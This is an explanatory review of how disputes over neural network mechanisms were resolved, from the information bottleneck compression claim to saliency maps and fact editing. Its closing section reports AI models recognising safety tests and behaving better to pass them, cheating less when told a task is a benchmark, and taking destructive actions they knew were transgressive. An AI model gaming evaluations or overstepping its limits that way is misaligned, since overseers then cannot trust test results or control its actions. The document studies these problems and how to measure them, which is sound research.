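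The article also reported doubts from Andrew Saxe, then at Harvard University. He said that some very large networks seem to generalise well without a long compression phase, because researchers stop their training early. Tishby replied that the networks Saxe's team had analysed differed from standard designs, but that the bottleneck limit still described their generalisation better than other methods did. Brenden Lake, a psychologist who studies how people learn handwritten characters, called Tishby's findings an important step, but saw nothing like the two phases in children, who can learn a new character from a single example.

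Tishby told the magazine about newer experiments on the MNIST digits with a network of 330,000 connections, more than a thousand times as many as the small network had. He said they showed the same two phases with an even sharper transition, and concluded, "I'm completely convinced now that this is a general phenomenon." The 2017 paper had reported only gradients for MNIST, so its readers could not check this evidence.

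Quanta Magazine wrote that the results held "at least in the cases they studied" and left open whether networks could generalise without compressing. But it also described compression as the phase in which a network becomes good at generalising, and it did not mention the networks trained on 5% of the patterns, which lost information about the label as they compressed.

### Shared code and an anonymous critique

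Saxe and colleagues submitted their critique to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. ICLR reviews papers on OpenReview, a website where anyone can read the submissions and discussion while the authors remain anonymous.

On 15 November 2017, Adrian Colyer, who summarised computer science papers on his blog The Morning Paper, wrote that the work of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby "fully justifies all of the excitement surrounding it". Nine days later, after a researcher had told him about the anonymous submission, he summarised the critique by Saxe and colleagues and called it an important update.

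Colyer noted that the critics had worked from code supplied by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby. This let them reproduce the original plot before changing anything. If they had written their own program and found no compression, a difference between the two programs might have explained the result. The shared code also let them test the original network instead of the very large ones Saxe had mentioned in September, so Tishby could no longer object that they had studied an unusual design. The remaining disagreement was about the activation function and the estimation method.

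In December 2019, three students on a machine learning course at the University of Virginia reproduced the critical paper by Saxe and colleagues as a class project. Lorenzen and colleagues published the code for their exact measurements.

### The exchange on OpenReview

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby answered the critique while it was still under review. According to Lorenzen and colleagues, they titled their reply "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", argued that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and gave an example of a ReLU network that went through both phases.

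The complaint about estimation had some merit, because Chelombiev and colleagues later showed that the critics' single range of bins suited some layers and epochs badly. But it also applied to the 2017 paper, whose results depended on an arbitrary choice of bins too. Neither side had a correct value to check its estimates against.

The ReLU example was evidence against the critics' broad statement about ReLU networks, which they later softened, but it could not show that all deep networks compress. The title of the reply overstated what the example could establish.

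Saxe and colleagues strengthened their paper in response to the objection by adding kernel density and nearest-neighbour estimates, which again did not show the two phases in ReLU networks.

ICLR accepted the critique by Saxe and colleagues as a poster for its 2018 conference, held in Vancouver from 30 April to 3 May, according to the paper's listing. Saxe and colleagues write in the abstract that none of the theory's three main claims "hold true in the general case".

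Some later readers thought the reply had settled the dispute. In *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference*, Herwana and Kadian (2022) wrote that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had "refuted" the critics' estimation method, and cited the OpenReview discussion. They did not mention the additional estimators, and they still listed the critique as an anonymous submission.

Herwana and Kadian also ran their own experiment, in which a ReLU network trained on MNIST-like images went through both phases. However, they trained it with the bottleneck objective, which rewards a network for discarding information about its input. When they made the penalty on that information stronger, the network took in less of it before it began to compress. The experiment shows that a network can fit first and compress later when its loss rewards compression, but the dispute was about networks whose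 loss doesn't, and they left those for future work.

### Citations without peer review

In March 2020, Geiger reported that the original paper had more than 700 citations, an average of at least 19 a month since it appeared. The total includes citations by critics, so it reflects how much attention the paper received, not how many researchers agreed with it.

Geiger added that the 2017 paper had not yet passed peer review. He mentioned this to justify including unpublished work in his own survey, since the field evidently accepted the practice. Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, submitted in June 2021, still listed the paper as unpublished, along with a 2019 sequel that contained the formal version of the theory.

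By then the critique had passed peer review twice, first as a conference paper and again as an extended version that Saxe and colleagues published in the *Journal of Statistical Mechanics* in December 2019. Peer review might not have caught the problem with the 2017 measurements, but reviewers could have asked for a second activation function or a second bin width, and either would have exposed it.

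### The original authors' later positions

Tishby continued to present the theory in full during 2018. The abstract of *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, an invited talk at the American Physical Society's March Meeting, called deep networks "provably optimal universal learning machines" for problems that meet a certain technical condition, and attributed this optimality to noisy gradients. In *Information Theory of Deep Learning*, a lecture at a school for information theorists, Tishby (2018) promised a proof that compression improves generalisation. Tishby's (2018) slides for a tutorial that September still said that compression happens because the weights spread towards maximum entropy, four months after the conference had published the evidence against that mechanism.

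The thesis contains the most detailed answer to the critics. Shwartz-Ziv posted it in February 2022, after Tishby's death. It responds to four objections:

| Objection | Answer in the thesis |
|---|---|
| ReLU networks do not compress | Other estimators found compression with ReLU, and the critics' fixed bins mixed unrelated factors |
| Networks can generalise without compressing | The critics used a toy linear network, and in theory each bit of compression is worth a doubling of the training examples |
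| The true I(X;T) is infinite or constant | Researchers can add noise for the measurement, or study a noisy network as a stand-in |
| Reversible networks keep all their information | Such networks may separate irrelevant from relevant information, so that the final step can discard it |

The last answer is a hypothesis, but it fits the finding that classes became easier to separate with depth in the reversible i-RevNet. The answer about noise is weaker, because the amount of noise then determines how much compression appears. The thesis's section on related work does not discuss the critics' finding that tanh networks compressed under full-batch gradient descent, which uses no random batches. The chapter still concludes that gradient noise produces efficient representations "through compression by diffusion".

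Shwartz-Ziv was more cautious elsewhere in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. He acknowledged that later studies of the information plane had conflicting results and that studies of compression and generalisation had mixed results, and he asked whether poor estimators or loose theoretical bounds were responsible. The abstract nevertheless presents the two phases as established.

Shwartz-Ziv's own work added to the mixed evidence. In 2020 he and Alemi studied infinitely wide networks, for which they could calculate or bound many information quantities. Geiger lists their study among those that found no compression and argued against a causal link between compression and generalisation. But in his thesis, Shwartz-Ziv wrote that compression had contributed to generalisation in these networks.

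By 2025 he had moved from I(X;T) to other measurements, co-authoring both studies of the dip in the middle layers of language models.

### What teaching texts say

Teaching materials in use in 2026 give incompatible accounts of the outcome. The lecture notes on physics-informed neural networks still give the 2017 explanation.

*Information Bottleneck and the Deep Learning Controversy*, an undated lecture page that was online in 2026, calls the observed compression "merely an artifact" of binning. This is too strong, because the falling estimates also reflected a real change, the clustering of representations, as the page explains a few lines later.

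It also wrongly describes the infinite value of I(X;T) as the critics' main argument, whereas Saxe and colleagues mainly argued that saturation made the estimates fall. And it applies the infinite-information argument to plain ReLU, which the proof does not cover.

A code example on the page is meant to show the artefact by shrinking a set of outputs so that the binned estimate falls. Instead, the printed estimate rises from 5.061 to 5.094 nats. The code fits its 30 bins to the range of the outputs each time, so the bins shrink too.

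Research papers can describe the dispute more accurately in less space. In October 2026, Spiridonov and colleagues reported that one team had found no compression phase with ReLU and that another had found that compression can occur with ReLU on a suitable task. Their summary implies, as the evidence does, that whether compression occurs depends on the network and the data.

### How long each step took

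The dates below are those on which each result first became public, which was often months before its formal publication.

| Step | First public | Months after the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that networks compress | March 2017 | 0 |
| Counterexample with ReLU, from Saxe and colleagues | By November 2017 | 8 |
| Proof that the true information is usually infinite, from Amjad and Geiger | February 2018 | 11 |
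| Explanation by clustering, from Goldfeld and colleagues | October 2018 | 19 |
| Exact measurement, from Lorenzen and colleagues | June 2021 | 51 |

The early steps were fast partly because the experiment was small. Anyone with the code could retrain a network of a few dozen neurons, and the list of 4,096 inputs was complete. Online posting also helped, since critics and the original authors could respond to each other without waiting for a journal.

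Progress slowed once researchers began to argue about estimation. For several years, they answered doubts about one estimator by introducing another, which relied on its own assumptions.

In 2021, Lorenzen and colleagues measured the information exactly by training networks with rounded outputs on the original 12-bit task. Other researchers had published that training method in 2018, so someone could have run the same experiment about three years earlier, but most teams were trying to improve estimates for ordinary networks instead of choosing a network in which they could compute the information exactly.

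Lorenzen and colleagues wrote that they had hoped to resolve the controversy over the compression phase with exact measurement, but had not, because whether the phase appeared still depended on the network.

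## How four other disputes about network mechanisms were resolved

Researchers resolved four other disputes about how networks work with tests that, unlike those in the compression dispute, did not require estimates of mutual information. They put back a disturbance that a method was supposed to remove, rescaled a network's weights, replaced its weights with random ones, or compared where a fact seemed to be stored with where they could best change it. Each test refuted only part of the original claim.

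### Batch normalisation and shifting inputs

Batch normalisation is a step that engineers add between a network's layers to speed up training. For each neuron, it takes the summed inputs x of all the examples in the current batch, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation s:

x̂ = (x − μ)/s, followed by y = ax̂ + b.

The network learns a and b, so it can use a different scale or mean if that works better. Suppose four examples give a neuron summed inputs of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Normalisation turns them into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If an update to the earlier layers changes the inputs to 14, 18, 22 and 26, the normalised values stay the same.

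Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed that their method speeds up training by making the inputs to later layers more stable. Those inputs keep changing as the earlier layers learn, so the later layers have to keep readjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy named this change internal covariate shift.

Their direct evidence for the explanation was small. They trained a network with three hidden layers on the MNIST digits and plotted the inputs to one typical neuron in the last of them. With normalisation, those inputs drifted less and the network learned faster. The evidence that the method itself worked was much stronger, and came from Inception, a large image network trained on ImageNet:

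| Network | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalisation | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With batch normalisation, 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same, with 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The often-quoted 14-times speed-up compares the first and third rows, so it includes the effects of a higher learning rate (the size of each training step) and of other changes such as removing dropout. Neither experiment separated the reduced shift from the method's other effects. One such effect, which Ioffe and Szegedy described themselves, is that doubling a layer's weights leaves its normalised output unchanged and halves the gradient for those weights, which helps keep training stable when the steps are large.

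By 2017 almost everyone used the method. According to a summary by CodyWild on the website ShortScience, Ali Rahimi made it a central example in a conference talk that compared machine learning to alchemy because its practitioners knew what worked but not why.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalisation helps training by stabilising the distribution of each layer's inputs. They trained VGG, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 15,000 steps, and it reached 83% test accuracy with batch normalisation and 80% without. They then added random noise after each normalisation layer, changing the noise's mean and variance at every step. This made the later layers' inputs less stable than those in the unnormalised network, but the noisy network trained almost as well as the normalised one and much better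 than the unnormalised one. The same amount of noise prevented the unnormalised network from training at all.

Ioffe and Szegedy were concerned with changes caused by the earlier layers' own learning, which random noise doesn't quite reproduce. To measure the effect of those changes, Santurkar and colleagues also computed each layer's gradient before and after updating all the layers below it. If normalisation reduces the shift that matters for training, the two gradients should be more alike in normalised networks, but they were often less alike. In a 25-layer linear network, the two gradients were almost uncorrelated when normalisation was used and hardly differed when it wasn't, yet the normalised network learned far better. Other ways of rescaling a layer's outputs also sped up training, even though they made the inputs shift more than in a network without normalisation.

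Huang and Yu (2020), in *An Internal Covariate Shift Bounding Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, replied that the noise experiment shows only that batch normalisation may help in several ways, possibly including by reducing the shift. They also considered gradients too sensitive to be a reliable measure of the shift. Their reply leaves the original explanation possible, but it doesn't explain why restoring so much of the shift barely affected the network's performance.

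Santurkar and colleagues proposed a new explanation, that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. Where the loss is smooth, the gradient changes little, so a direction computed at the start of a step is still good at the end, and training can take longer steps. Early in training, gradients along the direction of a step changed almost a hundred times less in their normalised network than in the unnormalised one.

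Evidence against this explanation soon appeared too. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) measured the curvature of the loss, which is low where the loss is smooth. Removing batch normalisation raised the curvature in image networks with 32 or 38 layers, as the explanation predicts, but lowered it in a network with 20 layers.

A further objection came from the relation between curvature and the step size η. If the loss near a minimum is ½λw², each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and a curvature λ of 10, w reaches the minimum in one step. At λ = 20, w changes sign at each step but stays the same size, and at λ = 25 it also grows by a factor of 1.5 each time. In general, gradient descent on this loss diverges when λ exceeds 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported experiments in which the largest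 curvature rose during full-batch training until it was at or just above 2/η, and then stayed there, with or without batch normalisation.

Santurkar and colleagues had seen a large difference in smoothness between linear networks with and without normalisation, but they had measured it over a distance 30 times as long as a training step. The 2021 experiments measured it over the length of one step and found the same value, 2/η, for both. As with the bins of the information plane, the difference depended on a scale that the researchers chose and that training never used. The difference at the longer distance could still explain why normalised networks tolerate larger steps, but it can't explain why they also learned faster at the same step size in the 2021 experiments.

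Santurkar and colleagues' proof of a supporting lemma, that batch normalisation brings the best weights closer to the starting weights, also failed. In *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, Dannemann and Junike (2025) gave a counterexample with one neuron and three training examples. They started the neuron at weights (1, 3), which are the best weights without normalisation. With normalisation, the best weights lie in the direction (5, 3), so the neuron starts away from its optimum. This refutes the lemma as a general rule. The paper's title is broader than this result, since one example can't show that normalisation never helps at the start.

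Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the explanation that normalisation helps through its effect on gradients. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) shows theoretically that gradients can grow exponentially with depth in networks without normalisation, and that normalisation limits them. *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits* (2026) tests the two candidate causes separately in experiments on layer normalisation, a related method that rescales across the neurons of a layer instead of across a batch. Networks that learned to normalise their activity did worse than networks with built-in layer normalisation. The difference disappeared when the researchers also reproduced layer normalisation's effect on gradients in the networks that had learned to normalise.

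*Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) still describes a formal explanation of why batch normalisation allows higher learning rates as elusive. It proposes that, without batch normalisation, the inputs to later layers increasingly concentrate along a single direction, which lowers the largest stable learning rate. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) reported a similar problem, in which a few activations deep in the network "explode" when the learning rate is too high. Both accounts are close to the effect on large steps that Ioffe and Szegedy mentioned in 2015.

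Their main explanation is still taught. Hanada and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) both present it without the objections, while the textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the shift and smoothing explanations complementary. The 2015 paper won a Test of Time Award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025. The award talk, ICML's *Batch Normalization* (2025), was subtitled "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected".

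### Flat minima and rescaled weights

At a flat minimum of the loss, small changes to the weights barely change the loss. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces the idea that flat minima generalise better to papers from 1993 and 1997. Those papers argued that a flat minimum takes less information to describe, because its weights can be stated less precisely, and that networks with simpler descriptions should generalise better. In 2016 Keskar and colleagues gave the idea new support when they found that training on smaller random batches led to both flatter minima and better performance on new data.

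Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) responded with an algebraic argument in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Multiplying the input of a ReLU neuron by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

The smallest case has one hidden neuron and two weights:

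f(x) = v · ReLU(ux).

Suppose the network should output 1 for the input 1, with a loss of ½(uv − 1)² for positive u. Every pair of positive weights with uv = 1 is a perfect solution, and they all define the same function. The largest curvature at such a solution is u² + v², which depends heavily on the pair:

| u | v | Output for input 1 | Largest curvature | Loss after adding 0.01 to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
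| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.00005 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 |

All three networks give the same answer to every new input, so they generalise equally well, although the last minimum is 5,000 times as sharp as the first. Sharpness in this sense therefore can't determine how well a network generalises. The argument doesn't depend on a training run or on the choice of estimator.

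The correlation Keskar and colleagues observed may still hold despite this. Ordinary training might rarely produce weights as unbalanced as 100 and 0.01, and among the minima it does produce, flatter ones might still generalise better. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), a review, drew the lesson that different definitions of "flat" can lead to very different conclusions.

A better definition measures each change relative to the size of the weight it affects. In the example, raising v by 1% instead of by 0.01 gives an output of 1.01 in all three rows. Multiplying each weight's curvature by the square of the weight builds this into the measure. The curvature for u is v² and the curvature for v is u², so the sum is u²v² + v²u² = 2 for every solution. Researchers proposed more general measures of this kind in 2019, including a scale-invariant one by Rangamani and colleagues and the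 one in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*.

A flatness measure that corrects for one kind of rescaling may still change under another. Suppose there are two hidden neurons with incoming weights of 1 and 1 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and 0.5. A measure that corrects a layer as a whole could multiply the sum of its squared weights, 2, by its total curvature, 0.5, which gives 1. Multiplying both incoming weights by 10 and dividing both outgoing weights by 10 leaves the measure at 1, but doing this to the first neuron alone raises it to about 25.5. Neither change alters the function the network computes. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* described this problem of neuron-by-neuron rescaling as unsolved in 2021. Correcting each weight separately solves it in this small example, but that only makes the measure well defined. Experiments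 are still needed to test whether the measure predicts generalisation.

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that whether flatness explains generalisation depends on the network and the data, even among two-layer ReLU networks. In one setting, they proved that the flattest solutions generalise. In another, some of the flattest solutions don't generalise, and training methods designed to seek flatness fail too. In a third, some of the flattest solutions also don't generalise, but the same methods still find ones that do. Flatness alone can't explain the third result, so something else in the training must steer the network away from the flat solutions that don't generalise.

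The step size, η, further complicates comparisons of sharpness. If full-batch training tends to hold the largest curvature near 2/η, then a network trained with η = 0.1 will spend much of its training at a curvature of about 20, and one trained with η = 0.01 at about 200. A difference in their sharpness therefore partly reflects the researcher's choice of step size.

The remaining claim is that some kinds of flatness help some networks generalise. In a 2025 experiment, Han and colleagues pushed an image network away from flat solutions, and its accuracy stayed lower. This supports the claim for that one network, but it doesn't support the older claim that any flat minimum generalises better than any sharp one.

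### Saliency maps and randomised weights

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer. The simplest method computes how much a small change in each pixel would change the network's score for a class. Guided backpropagation modifies this calculation by discarding negative values as it passes back through the ReLU neurons, which produces much cleaner pictures. Users judged these maps largely by eye, and a map that traced a bird's outline looked like good evidence that the network had recognised the bird.

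Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines, produces pictures similar to saliency maps without using the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), they therefore tested whether a map changes when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones all at once, cumulatively from the output layer back towards the input, or one layer at a time with the others left intact, and compared each new map with the original.

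Their example of a method that works is the gradient map of a network with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The map is the pair (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. An edge detector doesn't use the weights, so its maps before and after the change would be identical, with a correlation of 1.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained one network on correct labels and another on shuffled ones, and compared the maps. A method that explains how a network connects images to labels should give different maps for the two networks.

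The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on it, gave maps that did not depend on the weights or the training data. The comparison used three similarity scores, including pixel rank correlation and a measure of structural similarity, so the evidence of failure was not only visual.

Later work repeated the test and then questioned it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified did respond to random weights. For integrated gradients, one such method, the rank correlation with the original map fell close to zero when only the last layer of an Inception network was random. However, the results depended on how the researchers randomised the weights.

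*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raised the more serious objection that the outcome depends on the task. If an image contains one prominent object, maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. The researchers therefore built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. For example, one network learned to name the shape in each image, and another learned to name the digit in the same images. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object for each trained network, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. It passed the modified test, as did the plain gradient method.

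This result weakens the verdict on guided backpropagation but doesn't restore the earlier confidence in the method. On ordinary photographs, its maps can still look convincing when the network has learned nothing, so their appearance is not evidence of what the network uses. The researchers know which object matters in the two-object images, but not in ordinary photographs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* notes that in general nobody knows what the correct map is.

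Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence for the same reason. With the two-input network again, a faulty method that swaps the two values and returns (w₂, w₁) would pass because its map changes whenever the weights change, but it would assign each input the other's importance.

Researchers still use the test routinely. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image network, starting with the deepest layers, and finds that the maps change a great deal. The paper takes this change to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the learned weights.

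### Where a language model keeps a fact

Meng and colleagues claimed in 2022 that they could find where a language model stores a fact, and change the fact there. To find the location, they used causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model. In the first, the model reads a sentence such as "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts "Rome". In the second, the researchers add noise to the representation of "Colosseum", so the model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about. In the third, they keep the noise but restore a single internal representation from the first run.

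Suppose the probability of "Rome" is 0.9 in the clean run and 0.1 in the noisy one. If restoring one representation raises it to 0.5, that restoration recovers half of what the noise removed. Repeating this for every layer and every token gives a map of where the information passes through the model. The fully connected blocks, which process each token separately, had their strongest effects in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject's name.

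Meng and colleagues then built ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such block so that the model gives a new answer. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm the location. But a successful edit is only weak confirmation unless edits at other locations work less well.

If causal tracing shows where a network stores a fact, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing finds the strongest effect. Hase and colleagues tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that tracing did not indicate which layer to edit.

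Both results can hold, as a toy model shows. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total and passes the total on. Suppose layer 5 adds 4 points in favour of "Rome" over "Paris" and no other layer adds anything. The fact comes from layer 5, but an edit that subtracts 5 points in layer 5, 8 or 10 will switch the answer to "Paris". Tracing correctly identifies the source but gives little information about the best place to intervene.

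According to Hase and colleagues, tracing can still show where representations carry factual information, but that is a different question from which weights to change. They also kept two of the earlier findings. ROME works better on average when it targets the last token of the subject than when it targets another token, in line with the tracing results. The fully connected blocks are also a better target than the attention layers, which move information between tokens, though it took separate editing experiments to show this because tracing can find large effects in both.

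Even the agreement about the last token is not firm proof that tracing predicts good edits. Hase and colleagues note that a comparison across individual facts would give stronger evidence, because an average could reflect other influences, such as the choice of layer. The stronger claim, that tracing finds where a fact is stored and that editing there is the best way to change it, failed its most direct test. That test did not refute the weaker claim about the path information takes while the model processes a sentence.

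### Kinds of decisive test

| Dispute | Decisive test | Kind of test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Add shifting noise to the normalised outputs | Intervention | Rejection of the main explanation, and a new one that is itself disputed |
| Flat minima | Rescale the weights without changing the function | Invariance argument | Narrower claim |
| Saliency maps | Randomise the weights and compare the maps | Random-network baseline | Rejection of some maps as evidence, later limited to certain tasks |
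| Location of facts | Compare tracing with the success of edits | Failed prediction | Narrower claim |

An intervention is the strongest of these tests when the claim is about a cause. Santurkar and colleagues changed the supposed cause, the shift, while keeping the normalisation, and training hardly suffered. Replacing tanh with ReLU in the 2017 network was a less precise intervention, because it also changed how the outputs filled the bins.

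An invariance argument takes the least work, since a few lines of algebra can replace hundreds of training runs. It checks whether the measured quantity can change while the thing it is meant to explain stays the same. Sharpness, for example, can change while generalization does not. The proof about deterministic networks showed the opposite problem in the compression dispute, because the true I(X;T) stays constant for almost all weights while the network's performance improves. Both arguments ruled out only a particular measure, so researchers kept the underlying ideas and were free to look for better measures.

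A random-network baseline shows whether a method would give the same result whatever the network had learned. Researchers in the compression dispute were late to use one. Gabrié and colleagues came close in 2018, when they enlarged the random weights of untrained networks and saw the entropy of saturating layers rise and then fall. The fall can therefore occur without any learning. If the 2017 study had included such a comparison, readers would have had an early reason to suspect that weight growth caused the compression.

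A failed prediction is evidence against a claim only to the extent that the claim implies the prediction. Hase and colleagues assumed that the best place to edit a fact should be where it is stored, and their result could count against that assumption instead of against tracing.

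## Evidence standards for interpretability findings used in safety decisions

AI developers now cite measurements of a model's internal state as evidence about whether the model is safe. The clearest public examples are in the system cards that Anthropic publishes with each new model, which are long reports on testing. As with the information plane, it is often unclear what these measurements represent and whether another method would give the same result. A mistake could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

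### Internal evidence in system cards

Safety testers usually place a model in a staged situation and watch what it does. This works badly if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers responded with steering, which changes a hidden representation h while the model runs:

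h′ = h − αv.

Here v is a direction associated with being tested, and α sets how strongly the researchers steer against it. With steering, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

The rise shows that the original rate of zero was misleading, but 8% may not be the true rate either. Nanda and colleagues describe steering as only a partial remedy, so stronger steering might have raised the rate further. Strong steering in any direction can also disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to testing. Researchers can estimate this effect by steering with the same strength in random directions.

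Anthropic studied Claude Opus 4.6 with a tool that translates the model's hidden representations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the language model together. One copy describes a representation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the representation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked the descriptions by other methods.

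In the audit before the release of Opus 4.6, some of a tool's descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test without saying so. The research digest *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june* reports that the rate of such descriptions exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and that in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The rate was 4% in ordinary use, when nobody was testing the model.

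The 5% threshold is close to the 4% false-alarm rate. If each evaluation had 100 independent readings, chance alone would push about 21% of evaluations, or three or four of the 16, above the threshold. Ten exceeded it, which is more than chance would explain, but the count alone is not enough to tell which of the ten are real effects. Better evidence is that the rate changed as the researchers had predicted when they steered the model or made the evaluations more realistic.

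Anthropic has since applied such tools more widely. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company searched samples of training transcripts for internal signs of deception and evaluation awareness. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This internal evidence counts against the explanation that the model had misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

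In an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, a judge model scored the internal readings from each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

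The missing estimate matters because the rate of misbehaviour in real use could be much higher than the rate in testing. Suppose testers see misbehaviour in 1% of all transcripts, and none in the 43% where the model's awareness of being tested shaped a choice. The rate in the other 57% is then about 1.75%, which might also be the rate in real use. But if the model recognises tests in just those situations where it would otherwise misbehave, the real rate could be as high as 44%.

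One can measure the effect on behaviour without looking inside the network. Another LessWrong contributor, peralice (2026), did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* by adding a line to a prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and tested one environment, using the wording that had seemed most telling in earlier work. Peralice calls the result very tentative.

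### The weight of internal evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives some idea of how much the internal findings count. The third of the eight main claims in its argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings is that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how it trained the current models, and the alignment assessment, which includes internal evidence as one part. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

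Behaviour has changed the overall risk rating more visibly than readings of model internals have. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, and attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes such ratings as holistic judgements based on a lot of data. He thinks they usually lead to good decisions, and tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is still low.

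Safety decisions may come to rely more on interpretability findings. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that investigations of real incidents often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted.

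### Features from sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units of explanation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden representation h as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list:

f = ReLU(Ah + a) and ĥ = Bf + b.

Each entry of f is a feature, and the matching column of B is that feature's direction. Training adjusts A, B, a and b to minimise

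‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

with the lengths of the directions held fixed. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so for any given text most features stay at zero.

Suppose h = (3, 4) and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct h exactly by setting the first two features to 3 and 4, with a penalty of 7λ, or by setting the third to 5, with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the third feature because its penalty is lower. But the network that produced h may process the two numbers separately, so features that describe the representation compactly need not be the ones the network uses in its computation.

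An autoencoder can have many thousands of features, too many to label by hand. Researchers therefore show a language model some texts on which a feature is active, ask for a description, and score how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other texts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained Pythia language models of many sizes with versions whose weights were random. In many settings, autoencoders for the trained and random models had similar description scores and reconstruction accuracy.

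A random network can produce features that people can describe because it still receives meaningful words. If it represents the word "lie" similarly each time, a feature can respond reliably to that word and score highly. A feature that responded to lying in any wording would be far more useful to a safety team, but might score no higher. Heap and colleagues consider the usual scores useful but insufficient, and call for routine comparisons with random networks and measures of how abstract a feature is. Trained models may still have meaningful features that the average scores do not pick out.

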